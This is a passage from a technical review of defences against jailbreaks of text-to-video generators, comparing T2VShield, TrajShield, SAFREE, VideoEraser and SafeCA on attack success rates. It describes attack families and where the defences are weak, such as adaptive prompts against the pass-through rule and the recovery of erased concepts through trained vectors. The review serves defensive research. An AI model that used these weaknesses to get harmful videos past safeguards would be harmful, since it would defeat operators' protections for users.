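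The full system took 1,700.8 seconds for 100 prompts on one H100 processor, or about 17 seconds per video. The GPT-4o review took about 5 seconds per video. Harmless requests take as long to process as harmful ones. When the video check blocks a clip, the operator has already used the compute needed to generate it.

### Two rates for the same system

T2VShield's rate on Open-Sora with T2VSafetyBench prompts is 17.2% in the main results but 22.4% in the comparison of components, although both figures should be for the same system, generator and benchmark. With 280 prompts, each figure has a margin of error of four to five points, so chance could explain the gap if the two tests used different prompts.

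Liang's team also repeated the Open-Sora test at four video resolutions, and the defended rate stayed between 16.8% and 17.7%. Since those results varied by only about a point, the five-point gap probably reflects a difference in the setup rather than chance.

Two explanations for the difference are plausible, but neither is confirmed. The table of running times also gives 22.4%, but for CogVideoX, so the comparison of components may have used CogVideoX and been mislabelled. Alternatively, the main test may have used a stronger rewriting model than LLaVA, since its 17.2% is close to the rates with GPT-4o and DeepSeek. T2VShield removes 67% of harmful videos if the rate is 17.2% and 58% if it is 22.4%, but either way it beats every simple defence on Open-Sora. Liang and colleagues later tested T2VShield for *SafeCA* and found higher rates still, 29.5% on Open-Sora and 34.3% on CogVideo.

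### How general the results are

T2VShield lowered the jailbreak success rate on two open and three commercial generators, which is good evidence that it is model-agnostic. It is less clear whether it generalises across attacks, because Liang and colleagues concede that their two datasets may not cover all jailbreak techniques or all the risks of real use.

T2VShield presents the SafeWatch results as its test of generalisation to real-world harmful prompts. The 50 test descriptions come from SafeWatch-Bench, which also supplied all 860 examples in the pool that the defence searches, and the paper does not state that the team kept the test descriptions separate from the pool. Random draws from all two million clips would almost never overlap, but draws from a smaller selection could overlap considerably. Any overlap would help the defence, because the search would find the test prompt itself,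 already labelled as harmful.

Separating the clips might not be enough either. Chen and colleagues used captions of the real videos in SafeWatch-Bench as prompts for some of the generated ones, so a pool and a test set with no clips in common could still share descriptions.

The results show no clear sign of such an advantage. On Open-Sora, T2VShield removed about two thirds of the harmful videos from each prompt source. On CogVideoX, it removed 74% with SafeWatch prompts and 60% with T2VSafetyBench prompts, but the keyword list, which has no example pool, also did better with SafeWatch prompts, and by a wider margin.

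T2VSafetyBench is the better test of whether the examples help with unfamiliar prompts, since none of the examples come from it. But it is not fully independent of the design, because Liang's team used it to compare ways of retrieving examples and to study how many harmful examples to show. The team reports no separate set of prompts for making such choices. If they picked the settings that did best on these prompts, the reported rate is somewhat too favourable.

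The results also do not separate the attack families. A single rate for T2VSafetyBench combines plain harmful requests with prompts from several attack methods, so a defence could do well on the plain requests and poorly against one of the methods. The paper discusses 14 scenarios separately and describes metaphorical sexual content as difficult on both open generators. But the averages it gives for those scenarios (falling from 47.8% to 12.3% on CogVideoX and from 49.2% to 16.8% on Open-Sora) are identical to the totals for the SafeWatch test. At least one description of these figures must be wrong, so the analysis by scenario is hard to rely on.

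Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that T2VShield does not examine audio, although some newer generators produce sound with the picture. They excluded certain highly sensitive material, such as prompts about specific political figures, from rewriting and detection, and expect this to make their results slightly conservative. That would be true if those prompts reached the generator undefended and still counted in the rate. If the team dropped them from the test, the results could look either better or worse than they should.

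The paper's threat model allows the attacker to look at the videos and refine the prompt, but all the reported tests use fixed prompts written without regard to T2VShield. Liang and colleagues point out that low-resolution videos are quick to generate and would make such refinement easier. They have also released the form and the retrieval code, so an attacker could study a copy of the defence before approaching a service that uses it.

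## TrajShield: predicting how the scene will unfold

TrajShield, which Zou and colleagues presented in May 2026, has a language model predict what will happen in the scene, whereas T2VShield has one explain what the prompt means and why someone might have written it. Their example is a prompt for two men in a heated argument in a car park. No word in it belongs on a keyword list, and it contains no insult or threat for a toxicity classifier to detect, but the generator may add a fight.

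Zou and colleagues' static test for single frames and dynamic test for sequences both apply to the finished video. The distinction between explicit and temporally emergent risk is less sharp than it looks, because it depends on what a particular reader could infer from the prompt. TrajShield can only work if a language model can foresee the fight from the prompt, and in that case the risk could be inferred after all. "Temporally emergent" risk is therefore best understood as risk that anyone who reads only what the prompt states would miss.

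Miao and colleagues covered temporal risks in 2024, but mostly with prompts that state the harmful sequence, so Zou and colleagues are only partly right when they also write that earlier work overlooked this risk.

### The car park prompt in three stages

The first stage separates what stays fixed in the scene from what moves. The fixed part, E, covers the people, the place and the visual style, which in this example are two men, a car park and a realistic look. The moving part is their argument. TrajShield also records an "intent anchor", I, a statement of what the user wants, which here might be a tense confrontation.

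In the second stage, the language model extends the action into a series of states s₀, …, s_N. Zou and colleagues set N to 2, which gives a beginning, a middle and an end. Each state k receives three risk scores: cₖ for what the state contains, eₖ for how far it escalates from the state before, and pₖ for where it is likely to lead. The overall risk is the highest of the three,

rₖ = max(cₖ, eₖ, pₖ),

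and TrajShield looks for the first state whose risk reaches a threshold τ:

t_r = min { k : rₖ ≥ τ }.

The scores below are invented to show how this works, with an equally invented threshold of 0.6.

| State | Content | Escalation | Where it leads | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning: the men shout at each other | 0.1 | none | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Middle: one grabs the other's jacket | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
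| End: they exchange punches | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The middle state is the first to reach 0.6, and it does so only because of what it leads to, since nobody has thrown a punch yet. If the score were an average instead of a maximum, this state would score 0.57 and pass, and TrajShield would intervene one state later.

The third stage keeps everything before that point and rewrites the rest. Zou and colleagues require the rewrite to remove the risk, leave the harmless opening exactly as it was, keep the new action similar to the old one in type and genre, and still serve the user's intent. Their example replaces a physical fight with an intense verbal standoff rather than an unrelated peaceful scene. TrajShield then combines the unchanged opening and the new action into one prompt, which in this case might be: "Two men argue heatedly in a car park. They shout and point, then one shakes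 his head and walks back to his car."

The rewritten prompt still describes two men arguing in a car park, but it is safer because it now includes an ending, which leaves less for the generator to fill in. A rewrite that only toned down the language would still leave the ending open.

The earlier in the scene TrajShield finds a risk, the more of the user's request it changes. If the beginning had scored 0.7 for the risk of what it leads to, TrajShield would have rewritten the whole action, because there would have been no harmless opening to keep. It also rewrites the whole action when a prompt openly asks for a stabbing.

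If no state reaches the threshold, the original prompt goes to the generator unchanged. This spares ordinary requests needless edits, but a jailbreak that the language model misjudges also reaches the generator unchanged. The published procedure does not rescore the states after rewriting them or check the finished video. Zou and colleagues suggest adding a video check in future work.

### How often generators add harm nobody asked for

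TrajShield's premise has some independent support. *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (Cao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested a small open generator on 130 plainly harmless requests set in risky domains. About 24% of the videos contained harm, compared with 2.7% for 225 ordinary requests. Since 2.7% is roughly the error rate of the study's automatic judge, most of the difference should be real.

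The TrajShield paper also tests a prompt filter, a multimodal language model that decides whether to refuse each request. It blocked 366 of the 374 prompts that named the harm and none of the ordinary ones. It also blocked 27 of the 130 harmless requests in risky domains. These 27 were over-refusals, but the filter's only alternative was to let the requests through and risk a harmful video.

About three quarters of those 130 requests led to harmless videos, which is a difficulty for TrajShield. Rewriting every request would have changed around 99 of them unnecessarily, and rewriting none would have let 31 harmful videos through. To do better, the language model has to predict which scenes this particular generator will escalate. TrajShield has no access to the generator, so it makes the same prediction for every generator, and a plausible continuation of a story is at best a rough guide to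 what a given one will draw. In TrajShield's own test, prompts for harmful sequences of actions produced harmful videos 28% of the time on Kling and 92% on Sora 2.

Cao and colleagues also observed that unrequested harm is mostly visible in single frames. Across 509 requests that did not name any harm, including the 130, an image checker that looked at two frames per second cut the harmful frames shown from an average of 7.9 per video to 2.1. An operator worried mainly about arguments turning into fights could therefore get a good part of the benefit by checking the video, but would have to generate it first.

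Harm can also lie in the order of the frames. In *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave another open generator the unmodified T2VSafetyBench prompts for unsafe sequences of actions. For 32.7% of these prompts, at least one of four attempts produced a video that an order-aware judge found harmful but a single-frame checker let through. When 110 people rated a set of such clips, they blocked 70.6% with the frames in the right order but only 16.0% with the frames shuffled. A keyword filter blocked just 4% of the prompts. For this kind of harm, a defence that reads the prompt as a sequence of events has a clear advantage over one that checks words or single frames.

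### Plain unsafe prompts on six commercial generators

In their main test, Zou and colleagues ran their 700 plain unsafe prompts, 50 for each T2VSafetyBench category, on six commercial generators. TrajShield used DeepSeek-V3 as its language model. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent.

| Generator | No defence | TrajShield | Harmful videos removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixverse 5.5 | 70.0 | 15.6 | 78% |
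| Hailuo 2.3 | 68.9 | 18.1 | 74% |
| Kling 2.1 | 51.4 | 17.6 | 66% |
| Seedance 1.5 Pro | 69.9 | 18.3 | 74% |
| Veo 3.1 | 70.3 | 16.0 | 77% |
| Sora 2 | 90.7 | 20.9 | 77% |

TrajShield lowers the mean rate of harmful videos across the six models from 70.2% to 17.8%, a reduction of about three quarters. The paper's abstract gives the drop as 52.44%, but it is 52.44 percentage points. The paper's discussion of these results is unreliable. It attributes Sora's 90.71% to Kling, which had the lowest undefended rate, and presents Pixverse's 15.64% as the average of all six models. The figures in the table are more reliable because they agree with the results for the individual categories.

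TrajShield did well in the three temporal categories, which are closest to its purpose. Their average rate across the six generators fell from 66.6% to 14.3%. Undefended rates this high are fairly new. In the earlier version of their benchmark, Miao and colleagues found a temporal risk of 81.3% for Pika but at most about 10% for the other three generators, which were too weak to render such sequences.

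With TrajShield, the rate was highest for discrimination, at 24.7%, followed by violence at 23.0%. In a few cases TrajShield did not help. Kling's rate for videos that change one object into something unsafe was 20% with and without it, and copyright violations on Kling and Veo rose from 12% to 14%, which is one extra video out of 50.

However, these results provide little direct evidence about temporally emergent risk, because all 700 prompts were unsafe requests, including those in the temporal categories. Zou and colleagues did not run the test that best fits their premise, which would be to count how many of a separate set of harmless prompts, like the car park example, led to violent videos with and without TrajShield.

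Without a defence, 20% to 48% of the 50 SafeWatch descriptions led to harmful videos, depending on the generator. With TrajShield, the rate was below 6% on every generator and zero on Veo and Sora. Zero out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of around 6%, so the generators may differ less than these results suggest.

Nearly all the rates for single categories are even numbers, as they would be if the team made one video for each of the 50 prompts. One video may not be representative of a prompt's results. In the frame-order study, Cao and colleagues found that the verdict changed for 32% of their targets when the same prompt ran from a different random starting point. For unsafe sequences of actions, the success rate was 12.5% per video but 32.7% per prompt over four attempts. If TrajShield's remaining failures vary in the same way, a user who tries again would succeed more often than the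 18% rate suggests.

### Comparison with other defences

On three of the generators, Zou and colleagues compared TrajShield with a keyword list, Toxic-BERT, and a language model instructed to make the prompt safe while keeping its intent.

| Defence | Pixverse | Veo | Sora |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 70.3 | 90.7 |
| Keyword list | 62.3 | 58.7 | 82.4 |
| Toxic-BERT | 45.9 | 34.6 | 68.3 |
| Language-model rewriting | 31.3 | 42.2 | 51.6 |
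| TrajShield | 15.6 | 16.0 | 20.9 |

The comparison with simple rewriting matters most because it shows what predicting states adds. TrajShield's rates are 38% to 50% of those from simple rewriting. Human ratings give almost the same figures, so this is a substantial improvement on plain unsafe prompts.

The Toxic-BERT results are harder to accept. A classifier that reads only the prompt should block the same prompts on every generator. To lower Veo's rate from 70.3% to 34.6%, it must have blocked at least 36% of the prompts, leaving at most 64% to reach Sora. But Sora's rate with the classifier is 68.3% of all prompts. Variation between sets of videos could explain the four-point gap, or the classifier may not have acted as a simple filter in this test.

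Zou and colleagues do not compare TrajShield with T2VShield, although they cite it and it is the defence most similar to theirs. The later comparison in *SafeCA*, by Liang and colleagues, includes T2VShield but not TrajShield. None of these papers tests the two defences on the same prompts and the same generator, so the reported rates cannot show which is better.

### What each stage contributes

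To see which stages matter, Zou and colleagues removed them one at a time and repeated the test on Kling. Without the separation of scene and action, disturbing content rose from 18% to 48% and misinformation from 28% to 48%. Without the risk scores, disturbing content rose to 70% and gore from 20% to 60%.

Removing the final rewriting stage had the largest effect, and the results were strange. The next table compares them with Kling's undefended rates from the main test. The comparison should be fair because the full system's rates are identical in both tests.

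| Category | No defence | Full TrajShield | Without the rewriting stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 56% | 22% | 68% |
| Disturbing content | 74% | 18% | 78% |
| Illegal activities | 74% | 20% | 68% |
| Unsafe sequence of actions | 28% | 12% | 64% |
| Unsafe link between elements | 42% | 14% | 72% |

In four of the five categories, TrajShield without its last stage was worse than no defence. For violence and disturbing content, the difference could be chance, with only 50 prompts each, but the rises in the other two categories, from 28% to 64% and from 42% to 72%, are too large to be chance. Zou and colleagues discuss these results only as a drop in performance from the full system.

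One possible explanation is that the reduced version still passed the predicted states to the generator. Kling would then have received a clear description of the harmful beginning, middle and end, instead of a short prompt that it would have rendered incorrectly. If so, the first two stages produce something like a storyboard of the harm, and safety depends on the last stage always keeping it from the generator. The full system did this most of the time, but a version with a weaker language model might not.

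Zou and colleagues compared five language models, again on Kling. Gore ranged from 16% with Kimi K2 to 42% with Grok 4 Fast, and disturbing content from 18% with DeepSeek-V3 to 38% with Gemini 3 Flash. Averaged over all 14 categories, though, the models differ little, from 16.4% (GPT-4o) to 19.9% (Kimi K2). An operator choosing among them should therefore check the categories that matter most to its service. All five are large general-purpose models. T2VShield mostly ran on a seven-billion-parameter model, and there are no results for TrajShield with a model of that size.

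### Five sources of prompts

Zou and colleagues base their claim about generality on a further test with prompts from five sources. One was the plain T2VSafetyBench set. The other four were attack methods, roughly one per attack family: DACA for disguise, Ring-A-Bell for search, SceneSplit for splitting and SPARK for omission.

Without a defence, SceneSplit and SPARK were the most effective sources on most generators, with success rates of 93.3% and 95.1% on Sora. Ring-A-Bell was comparatively weak on every generator except Sora. With TrajShield, the success rate was between about 6% and 21% for every combination of source and generator. For SPARK, it was 12.9% on Seedance and 18.1% on Kling.

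From this, Zou and colleagues conclude that TrajShield's effectiveness is "largely invariant to the attack type" and that it works at a more fundamental level than defences built around one pattern. The first claim describes the data fairly if "largely" is read loosely, since the highest rate, 21%, is more than three times the lowest, 6%. The results also cover attacks from quite different families, including two that exploit how a video unfolds, so they provide broader evidence than a single pooled rate would.

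The second half doesn't follow, because any defence that has a language model write a new prompt throws away most of the attacker's wording, along with whatever depended on it. Simple language-model rewriting does this too, and might have shown the same stability at a higher level. The published comparison with other defences covers only the plain prompts and the everyday ones, so we can't tell whether the stability comes from predicting the scene or from rewriting the prompt.

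All the prompts were also fixed in advance. None of the four attack methods was designed to defeat TrajShield, so none was built to disrupt the language model's prediction that a scene will turn harmful, on which the rest of the defence depends. If that prediction fails, the pass-through rule sends the attacker's prompt to the generator unchanged. Low rates on fixed prompts show that the prediction rarely fails by accident, but an attacker who targets it might still be able to make it fail.

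TrajShield's predictions may also be less reliable for longer videos, because it uses three states whatever the length of the clip. Each state covers about two seconds of a six-second video but ten seconds of a thirty-second one, so a state that sounds harmless as a whole could contain a short violent moment. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that three states are too coarse for long or complicated scenes. They could increase N, the number of states, but each added state is another chance to flag a harmless prompt.

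### Harmless prompts

TrajShield barely changed the two quality measures, CLIP similarity and temporal consistency, on 300 everyday prompts from MSVD. CLIP similarity went from 0.719 to 0.717 on Pixverse, from 0.717 to 0.701 on Veo and from 0.715 to 0.716 on Sora. Temporal consistency changed by no more than 0.002 on any of the three generators. Simple language-model rewriting lowered both measures on all three, and temporal consistency on Pixverse fell from 0.908 to 0.889.

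The drop on Veo is small, but it is about as large as the drops from simple rewriting on Pixverse and Sora (0.018 and 0.011), so TrajShield's advantage in quality is not uniform. Chance probably explains some of these differences, since the keyword list cannot alter a video that it lets through, yet similarity on Pixverse fell to 0.688 with it, further than with any other defence.

Zou and colleagues do not report how many of the 300 prompts TrajShield rewrote. The number matters because TrajShield passes a prompt with no risky state to the generator unchanged. If it left nearly all of them unchanged, the scores show that it recognises everyday scenes as safe, but not how well it rewrites prompts. If it rewrote many, the scores are better evidence of the quality of its rewrites, but rewriting so many harmless prompts would itself be a problem.

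As with T2VShield, testing on everyday prompts doesn't show how the defence handles borderline requests. For example, a director might have a legitimate reason to ask for a scene in which two men argue and then drive away, but this resembles the paper's own example of risk. For image generators, *OVERT* (2025) provides 4,600 harmless prompts that look risky and 1,785 unsafe ones. A similar set for video would need scenes that come close to violence without becoming violent. Tests on it should measure how often TrajShield changes such a scene and how often the user would still accept the result.

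## SAFREE, VideoEraser and SafeCA: intervening inside the generator

SAFREE, VideoEraser and SafeCA leave the user's prompt unchanged and change what the generator computes from it, whereas T2VShield and TrajShield give the generator a different prompt. SAFREE mainly changes the vectors the text encoder produces, VideoEraser also changes the noise the generator predicts at each step, and SafeCA changes the keys and values in cross-attention.

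None of the three methods alters the generator's weights. *SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024) calls its method architecture-agnostic, and *VideoEraser* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls its method plug-and-play. Both descriptions are fair for someone who runs the generator. But all three methods have to read and overwrite the generator's internal values during generation, so none is model-agnostic in the strict sense.

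Yoon and colleagues point out an advantage of working on vectors instead of words. Even an attack prompt that looks like gibberish to a person passes through the same text encoder as any other prompt, so its vectors may reveal a meaning that a word list misses.

### SAFREE: moving words away from unsafe concepts

The operator starts by listing phrases for something the generator must not show, such as several terms for nudity. The text encoder turns these phrases into vectors, which form the columns of a matrix C. All weighted sums of the columns make up the unsafe subspace. The matrix

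P_C = C(CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ

picks out the part of a vector that lies in this subspace, and I − P_C, where I is the identity matrix, picks out the rest.

To find the words responsible for a risk, SAFREE leaves out one word i at a time, averages the vectors of the remaining words into p̄ᵢ, and computes

dᵢ = ‖(I − P_C) p̄ᵢ‖,

the distance between what remains of the prompt and the unsafe subspace. If leaving out a word increases the distance, that word was pulling the prompt towards the subspace. SAFREE flags a word if its dᵢ is more than 1% above the average for the other words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a six-word prompt gives distances of 2.00 for five words and 2.05 for the sixth. The limit for the sixth word is 1.01 × 2.00 = 2.02, so SAFREE flags it and leaves the others alone.

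This rule compares the words of a prompt with one another, so it relies on the harm being concentrated in a few words that stand out from the rest. If every word is equally suggestive or equally innocent, it flags none of them.

SAFREE replaces the vector p of each flagged word with

p′ = P_prompt (I − P_C) p.

The factor I − P_C removes the unsafe part. P_prompt then projects the result onto the space spanned by the averages p̄ᵢ, so that the new vector still fits the sentence. This projection can restore some of the unsafe part, because the prompt's space may overlap with the unsafe one.

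The generator receives the changed vectors for only some of the denoising steps. Their number is

t′ = 10 · sigmoid(1 − cos(p, p′)),

rounded to a whole number, where p and p′ now stand for the whole prompt before and after projection, and the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Yoon and colleagues present this as a way to filter harmful prompts more strongly than harmless ones, but the formula leaves little room for that. It gives 5 steps if the projection changes nothing and 7 if the old and new vectors are at right angles. Even vectors pointing in opposite directions would give only 9. Many video generators take 25 to 50 steps, so according to the published formula, most steps use the original vectors. This can work only if the filtered steps largely determine what the video shows.

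A further component reduces some of the coarse structure in the unfinished clip, after comparing it under the original and the filtered prompt. (The paper's formula reduces values that are higher under the filtered prompt, while its text describes reducing those that are lower.)

Yoon and colleagues tested video generation on 296 openly harmful prompts from the SafeSora safety dataset, with GPT-4o as the judge. On CogVideoX-5B, the share of unsafe videos fell from 75.8% to 30.3% for sexual content and from 92.6% to 48.1% for animal abuse. It fell much less for violence, from 80.1% to 59.0%, and for racism, from 73.3% to 64.4%. ZeroScope, another open generator, also improved most on sexual content and least on racism. A short list of phrases probably describes nudity better than it describes racism, which often depends on who does what to whom. The largest drop on CogVideoX-5B, for sexual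 content, is also based on few prompts, since the percentages imply 33 sexual prompts and 166 violent ones.

The SAFREE paper tests jailbreaks only on image generators. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, SAFREE lowered the attack success rate for nudity from 83.1% to 11.4% on prompts from Ring-A-Bell and from 95.7% to 58.5% on prompts from another method, MMA-Diffusion. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that SAFREE can fail when prompts are much more implicit or lead to harmful content through a chain of reasoning. This suggests that SAFREE would struggle against attacks that use disguise, and probably against those that use splitting or omission too.

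### VideoEraser: changing the predicted noise as well

VideoEraser finds risky words in almost the same way as SAFREE, but it divides the distance after leaving out a word by the distance for the full prompt, and flags the word if the ratio is at least 1.01. As published, the replacement formula projects every flagged word onto the direction of the prompt's average vector, so each one becomes a scaled copy of that average. This erases most of the word's own meaning, but the average may still contain a trace of the concept because the flagged word contributed to it.

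The margin has to be close to 1% for the method to work well. Xu and colleagues erased "garbage truck" from AnimateDiff, an open generator that adds motion to the image generator Stable Diffusion, and had an image classifier score how recognisable various objects were. With a margin of 0.1%, the average score for other objects was 18.3%, compared with 58.7% at 1%. With a margin of 5%, the truck still scored 13.2%, compared with 3.9% at 1%.

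VideoEraser's other component works on the noise. At each step, a diffusion generator usually predicts the noise in the unfinished clip z without the prompt, written ε(z), and again with it, written ε(z, p). It then exaggerates the difference by a factor w:

ε(z) + w[ε(z, p) − ε(z)].

VideoEraser adds a prediction for the forbidden concept e and subtracts its influence:

ε(z) + w[(ε(z, p) − ε(z)) − μ(ε(z, e) − ε(z))].

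The correction strength μ increases over the denoising steps, so that it interferes little with the early steps, which set the composition. It also depends on how much the predictions for the prompt and the concept differ, averaged over all frames. All frames therefore get the same μ, which should keep motion smooth.

Xu and colleagues argue that μ stops an attack prompt from cancelling the correction. Their formula only partly supports this, because μ is proportional to the difference between the two predictions and would be zero if they were identical, which is when the correction matters most. A multiplier of 1,000 keeps μ large until the difference is very small, so the problem may be only theoretical.

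In principle, correcting the noise could also help against omission. If the generator starts turning an argument into a fight, a correction away from violence could act on the unfinished clip even though the prompt contains no violent words. The paper has no test designed for this.

### VideoEraser on open requests and jailbreaks

VideoEraser works best on things with a clear name and appearance. For ten everyday objects, it reduced the classifier's average score for the erased object from 77.4% to 3.5%. For five celebrities, the recognition rate fell from 59.6% to 5.0%. For the styles of five painters, it fell only from 93% to 55%, where random guessing would give 20%. Xu and colleagues describe the method as less effective for broad or abstract concepts, such as nudity.

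Harmful content in SafeSora falls between these extremes. The table gives the average harm scores, as percentages, that Xu and colleagues obtained from GPT-4o for AnimateDiff videos.

| Category | No defence | SAFREE | VideoEraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 75.7 | 52.4 | 42.7 |
| Terrorism | 51.2 | 52.8 | 43.6 |
| Racism | 76.0 | 55.1 | 41.8 |
| Pornography | 90.0 | 41.2 | 29.4 |
| Animal abuse | 71.9 | 43.0 | 31.9 |

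Erasing one object lowered the average score for the other nine from 71.8% to 60.1%. A safety policy has to cover far more than one concept. Xu and colleagues used 13 terms for violence alone, from "physical assault" to "self-harm", but they measured the effect on unrelated content only when erasing a single object, painter or celebrity. Erasing a full list of terms could degrade unrelated content more.

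Generation took 35% to 51% longer per frame, depending on the generator. The extra noise predictions do not depend on one another, so an operator with spare processors could run them in parallel and avoid most of the delay.

Xu and colleagues also ran published collections of jailbreak prompts for nudity on AnimateDiff. These are the attack success rates in per cent:

| Source of prompts | No defence | SAFREE | VideoEraser |
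|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-A-Bell, three versions | 92.6 to 95.8 | 57.9 to 66.3 | 26.3 to 34.7 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 65.5 | 39.6 | 21.2 |
| P4D, 151 prompts | 78.8 | 57.6 | 39.1 |
| P4D, 121 prompts | 57.9 | 47.9 | 15.6 |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 55.6 | 41.6 | 10.6 |

SAFREE removed 86% of the successful Ring-A-Bell attacks on Stable Diffusion but only 31% to 38% on AnimateDiff, although the two generators are closely related. Part of the gap may come from scoring, since a video counted as a successful attack if even one frame was explicit. Xu's team also replaced SAFREE's list of concepts with their own, which could have weakened the defence. Still, a defence's results on images seem to be a poor guide to how well it protects video.

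VideoEraser did better than SAFREE on every collection, and a test of its components suggests that most of this advantage came from correcting the noise. When VideoEraser changed only the text vectors, one version of Ring-A-Bell succeeded 61.1% of the time, close to its 57.9% against SAFREE. The rate was 35.8% with only the change to the noise and 26.3% with both changes.

These prompts cover little of what an attacker might try. They all concern nudity, most belong to the search family, and other teams made them for image generators without VideoEraser in mind. Xu and colleagues also used Ring-A-Bell to make prompts for cars, and VideoEraser lowered the success rate from 78% to 16%. This extends the result to another subject, but with the same method of attack.

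### Recovering erased concepts

A generator may still be able to produce a concept after it has been erased, even if ordinary prompts no longer produce it. *PROBE* (Xie, Zhang and Liu, 2026) tested this by training vectors for a few made-up words on sample videos of the concept, while keeping all the generator's weights fixed. If the concept reappears, the generator must have kept most of what it needs to produce it. The table shows how often a detector found nudity, in per cent. T2VUnlearning, unlike SAFREE, retrains part of the generator.

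| Generator | Original | SAFREE | SAFREE, after recovery | T2VUnlearning | T2VUnlearning, after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | 56.1 | 35.2 | 56.2 | 19.6 | 28.9 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 56.1 | 38.5 | 58.3 | 11.1 | 12.4 |
| Wan2.2-5B | 67.3 | 45.8 | 51.7 | 18.6 | 31.3 |

The trained vectors undid all of SAFREE's effect on both versions of CogVideoX and just over a quarter of it on Wan. Retraining resisted the vectors better, especially on CogVideoX-5B, but they still undid some of its effect on all three generators.

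SAFREE never changes the weights, so the concept's survival was expected. The experiment also showed that trained vectors could get past the filter while it was running. A user of a hosted service cannot normally supply such vectors, because the service accepts only text. When Xie and colleagues ran an existing search method that uses ordinary text against T2VUnlearning, nudity rose only from 19.6% to 20.5%. Someone who has downloaded an open generator can supply any vectors, but they can also switch SAFREE off. Recovery is therefore a bigger worry for retrained models with public weights, whose developers rely on the concept being gone.

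Xie and colleagues also report that suppressed concepts can return later in a video, which an average over frames would hide. Their evidence is mixed. Detection scores for "parachute" fluctuate from frame to frame under SAFREE, those for nudity drift upwards over the clip, and those for celebrities stay flat. But the variance they give for the nudity scores is about 0.0001 (a standard deviation of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1), so the drift must be small.

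Human ratings only sometimes agree with the detector. On Wan, the average rating for nudity under SAFREE rose from 0.70 to 1.27 after recovery, slightly above the original generator's 1.25. On CogVideoX-2B, people rated objects erased by T2VUnlearning as less recognisable after the recovery attempt, although the classifier's scores rose.

The study did not include VideoEraser. VideoEraser also leaves the weights unchanged, so the model must still contain the erased concept, but trained vectors might not get past VideoEraser's correction of the noise. *CleanVideo* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a newer erasure method against attempts to recover erased concepts, and reports that it outperforms earlier methods as long as "the protected pipeline remains intact". An operator can ensure this on its own servers, but not in copies of the model that others have downloaded.

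### SafeCA: comparing attention with normal behaviour

SAFREE and VideoEraser need a list of forbidden concepts. SafeCA instead records how the generator's cross-attention behaves on clean prompts, and reduces activity that departs from this pattern. Liang and colleagues suspect that jailbreaks work by making the generator respond too strongly to certain words.

For each chosen denoising step and transformer block, SafeCA computes

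f = (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ Vⱼ,

where Aᵢⱼ is the attention that patch i pays to word j, Vⱼ is the word's value vector, and N is the number of patches. This is the average information that the words contribute to the clip at that point. Over a set of clean prompts, SafeCA stores the mean and variance of these features, their main directions of variation, and a threshold, for example one that 85% of the clean samples stay below. About 64 clean prompts were enough for stable results.

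Liang's team chose to intervene in the first 60 denoising steps and 16 of the 28 blocks, which gives 960 places to intervene. Jailbreak and clean prompts differ most at the end of denoising, but by then the harmful content has accumulated, so SafeCA acts earlier. The team picked the 16 blocks where the two kinds of prompt differed most, mainly in the middle of the network and some deeper parts. *Where Concept Erasure Should Occur* (2026) instead presents an erasure method that learns the depth at which to intervene together with what to change there.

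### Damping one activation

At each of these places, SafeCA multiplies a word's key and value by a number G between 0.001 and 1. A smaller value directly reduces what the word contributes to the picture. G is the product of three factors, called attention masking, energy normalisation and a semantic adapter.

Attention masking starts from the normalised offset, which measures how far an activation a lies above its normal mean m in units of the standard deviation s:

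z = (a − m) / s.

If z exceeds the threshold τ, the factor shrinks exponentially with the excess:

G₁ = exp(−0.7 · max(0, z − τ)).

Suppose that m = 0.20, s = 0.05 and τ = 1.5, and that a word in a new prompt has an activation of 0.35 (all four numbers are invented). The offset is (0.35 − 0.20) / 0.05 = 3.0, which is 1.5 above the threshold τ, so G₁ = exp(−1.05) ≈ 0.35.

Energy normalisation limits the activation to within 0.2 standard deviations of the mean. In the example, the upper limit is 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.21, so G₂ = 0.21 / 0.35 = 0.60.

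The semantic adapter checks whether the attention pattern as a whole has moved away from the main directions found for clean prompts. With d for the size of this deviation and σ for a smooth function, presumably one that runs from 0 to 1,

G₃ = 1 − 0.05 · σ(d − τ).

This factor can therefore remove at most 5%. If it removes the full 5% here, G = 0.35 × 0.60 × 0.95 ≈ 0.20, and the word keeps about a fifth of its normal key and value at this step and block.

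These settings also affect ordinary prompts. If normal activations follow a bell curve, about 42% of them lie more than 0.2 standard deviations above the mean, so energy normalisation will shrink them. In the example, an activation of 0.25, one standard deviation above the mean, would shrink to 84% of its value. The masking threshold also affects ordinary prompts, because it is set so that 15% of clean samples exceed it.

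### SafeCA's results and its effect on harmless videos

Liang and colleagues tested SafeCA on prompts from T2VSafetyBench and on prompts that four attack methods produced from the benchmark's harmful ones. Attack success rates are percentages.

| Source of prompts | No defence | SafeCA | Harmful videos removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2VSafetyBench | 54.29 | 23.93 | 56% |
| SneakyPrompt | 57.14 | 18.33 | 68% |
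| AutoDAN | 61.07 | 20.46 | 66% |
| DACA | 25.56 | 9.51 | 63% |
| T2V-OptJail | 59.29 | 24.33 | 59% |

Human ratings fell by almost the same proportions. SafeCA also removed about 55% of the harmful videos on both Open-Sora and CogVideo, and 53% with SafeWatch prompts, for which the team kept the same settings. (The reduction of "about 20%" in the paper's abstract is relative to T2VShield, so it understates the effect compared with no defence.)

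SafeCA adds only about 0.1 seconds per video, whereas T2VShield takes about 17. The operator must also collect the clean statistics once for each generator.

The ablation, which adds the components one at a time, shows where the improvement comes from:

| Version | Attack success rate | Semantic distance, clean videos | SSIM, clean videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 54.29% | 0 | 1 |
| Attention masking | 34.72% | 0.0179 | 0.3312 |
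| With energy normalisation | 27.81% | 0.0224 | 0.3375 |
| With semantic adapter | 23.93% | 0.0316 | 0.3449 |

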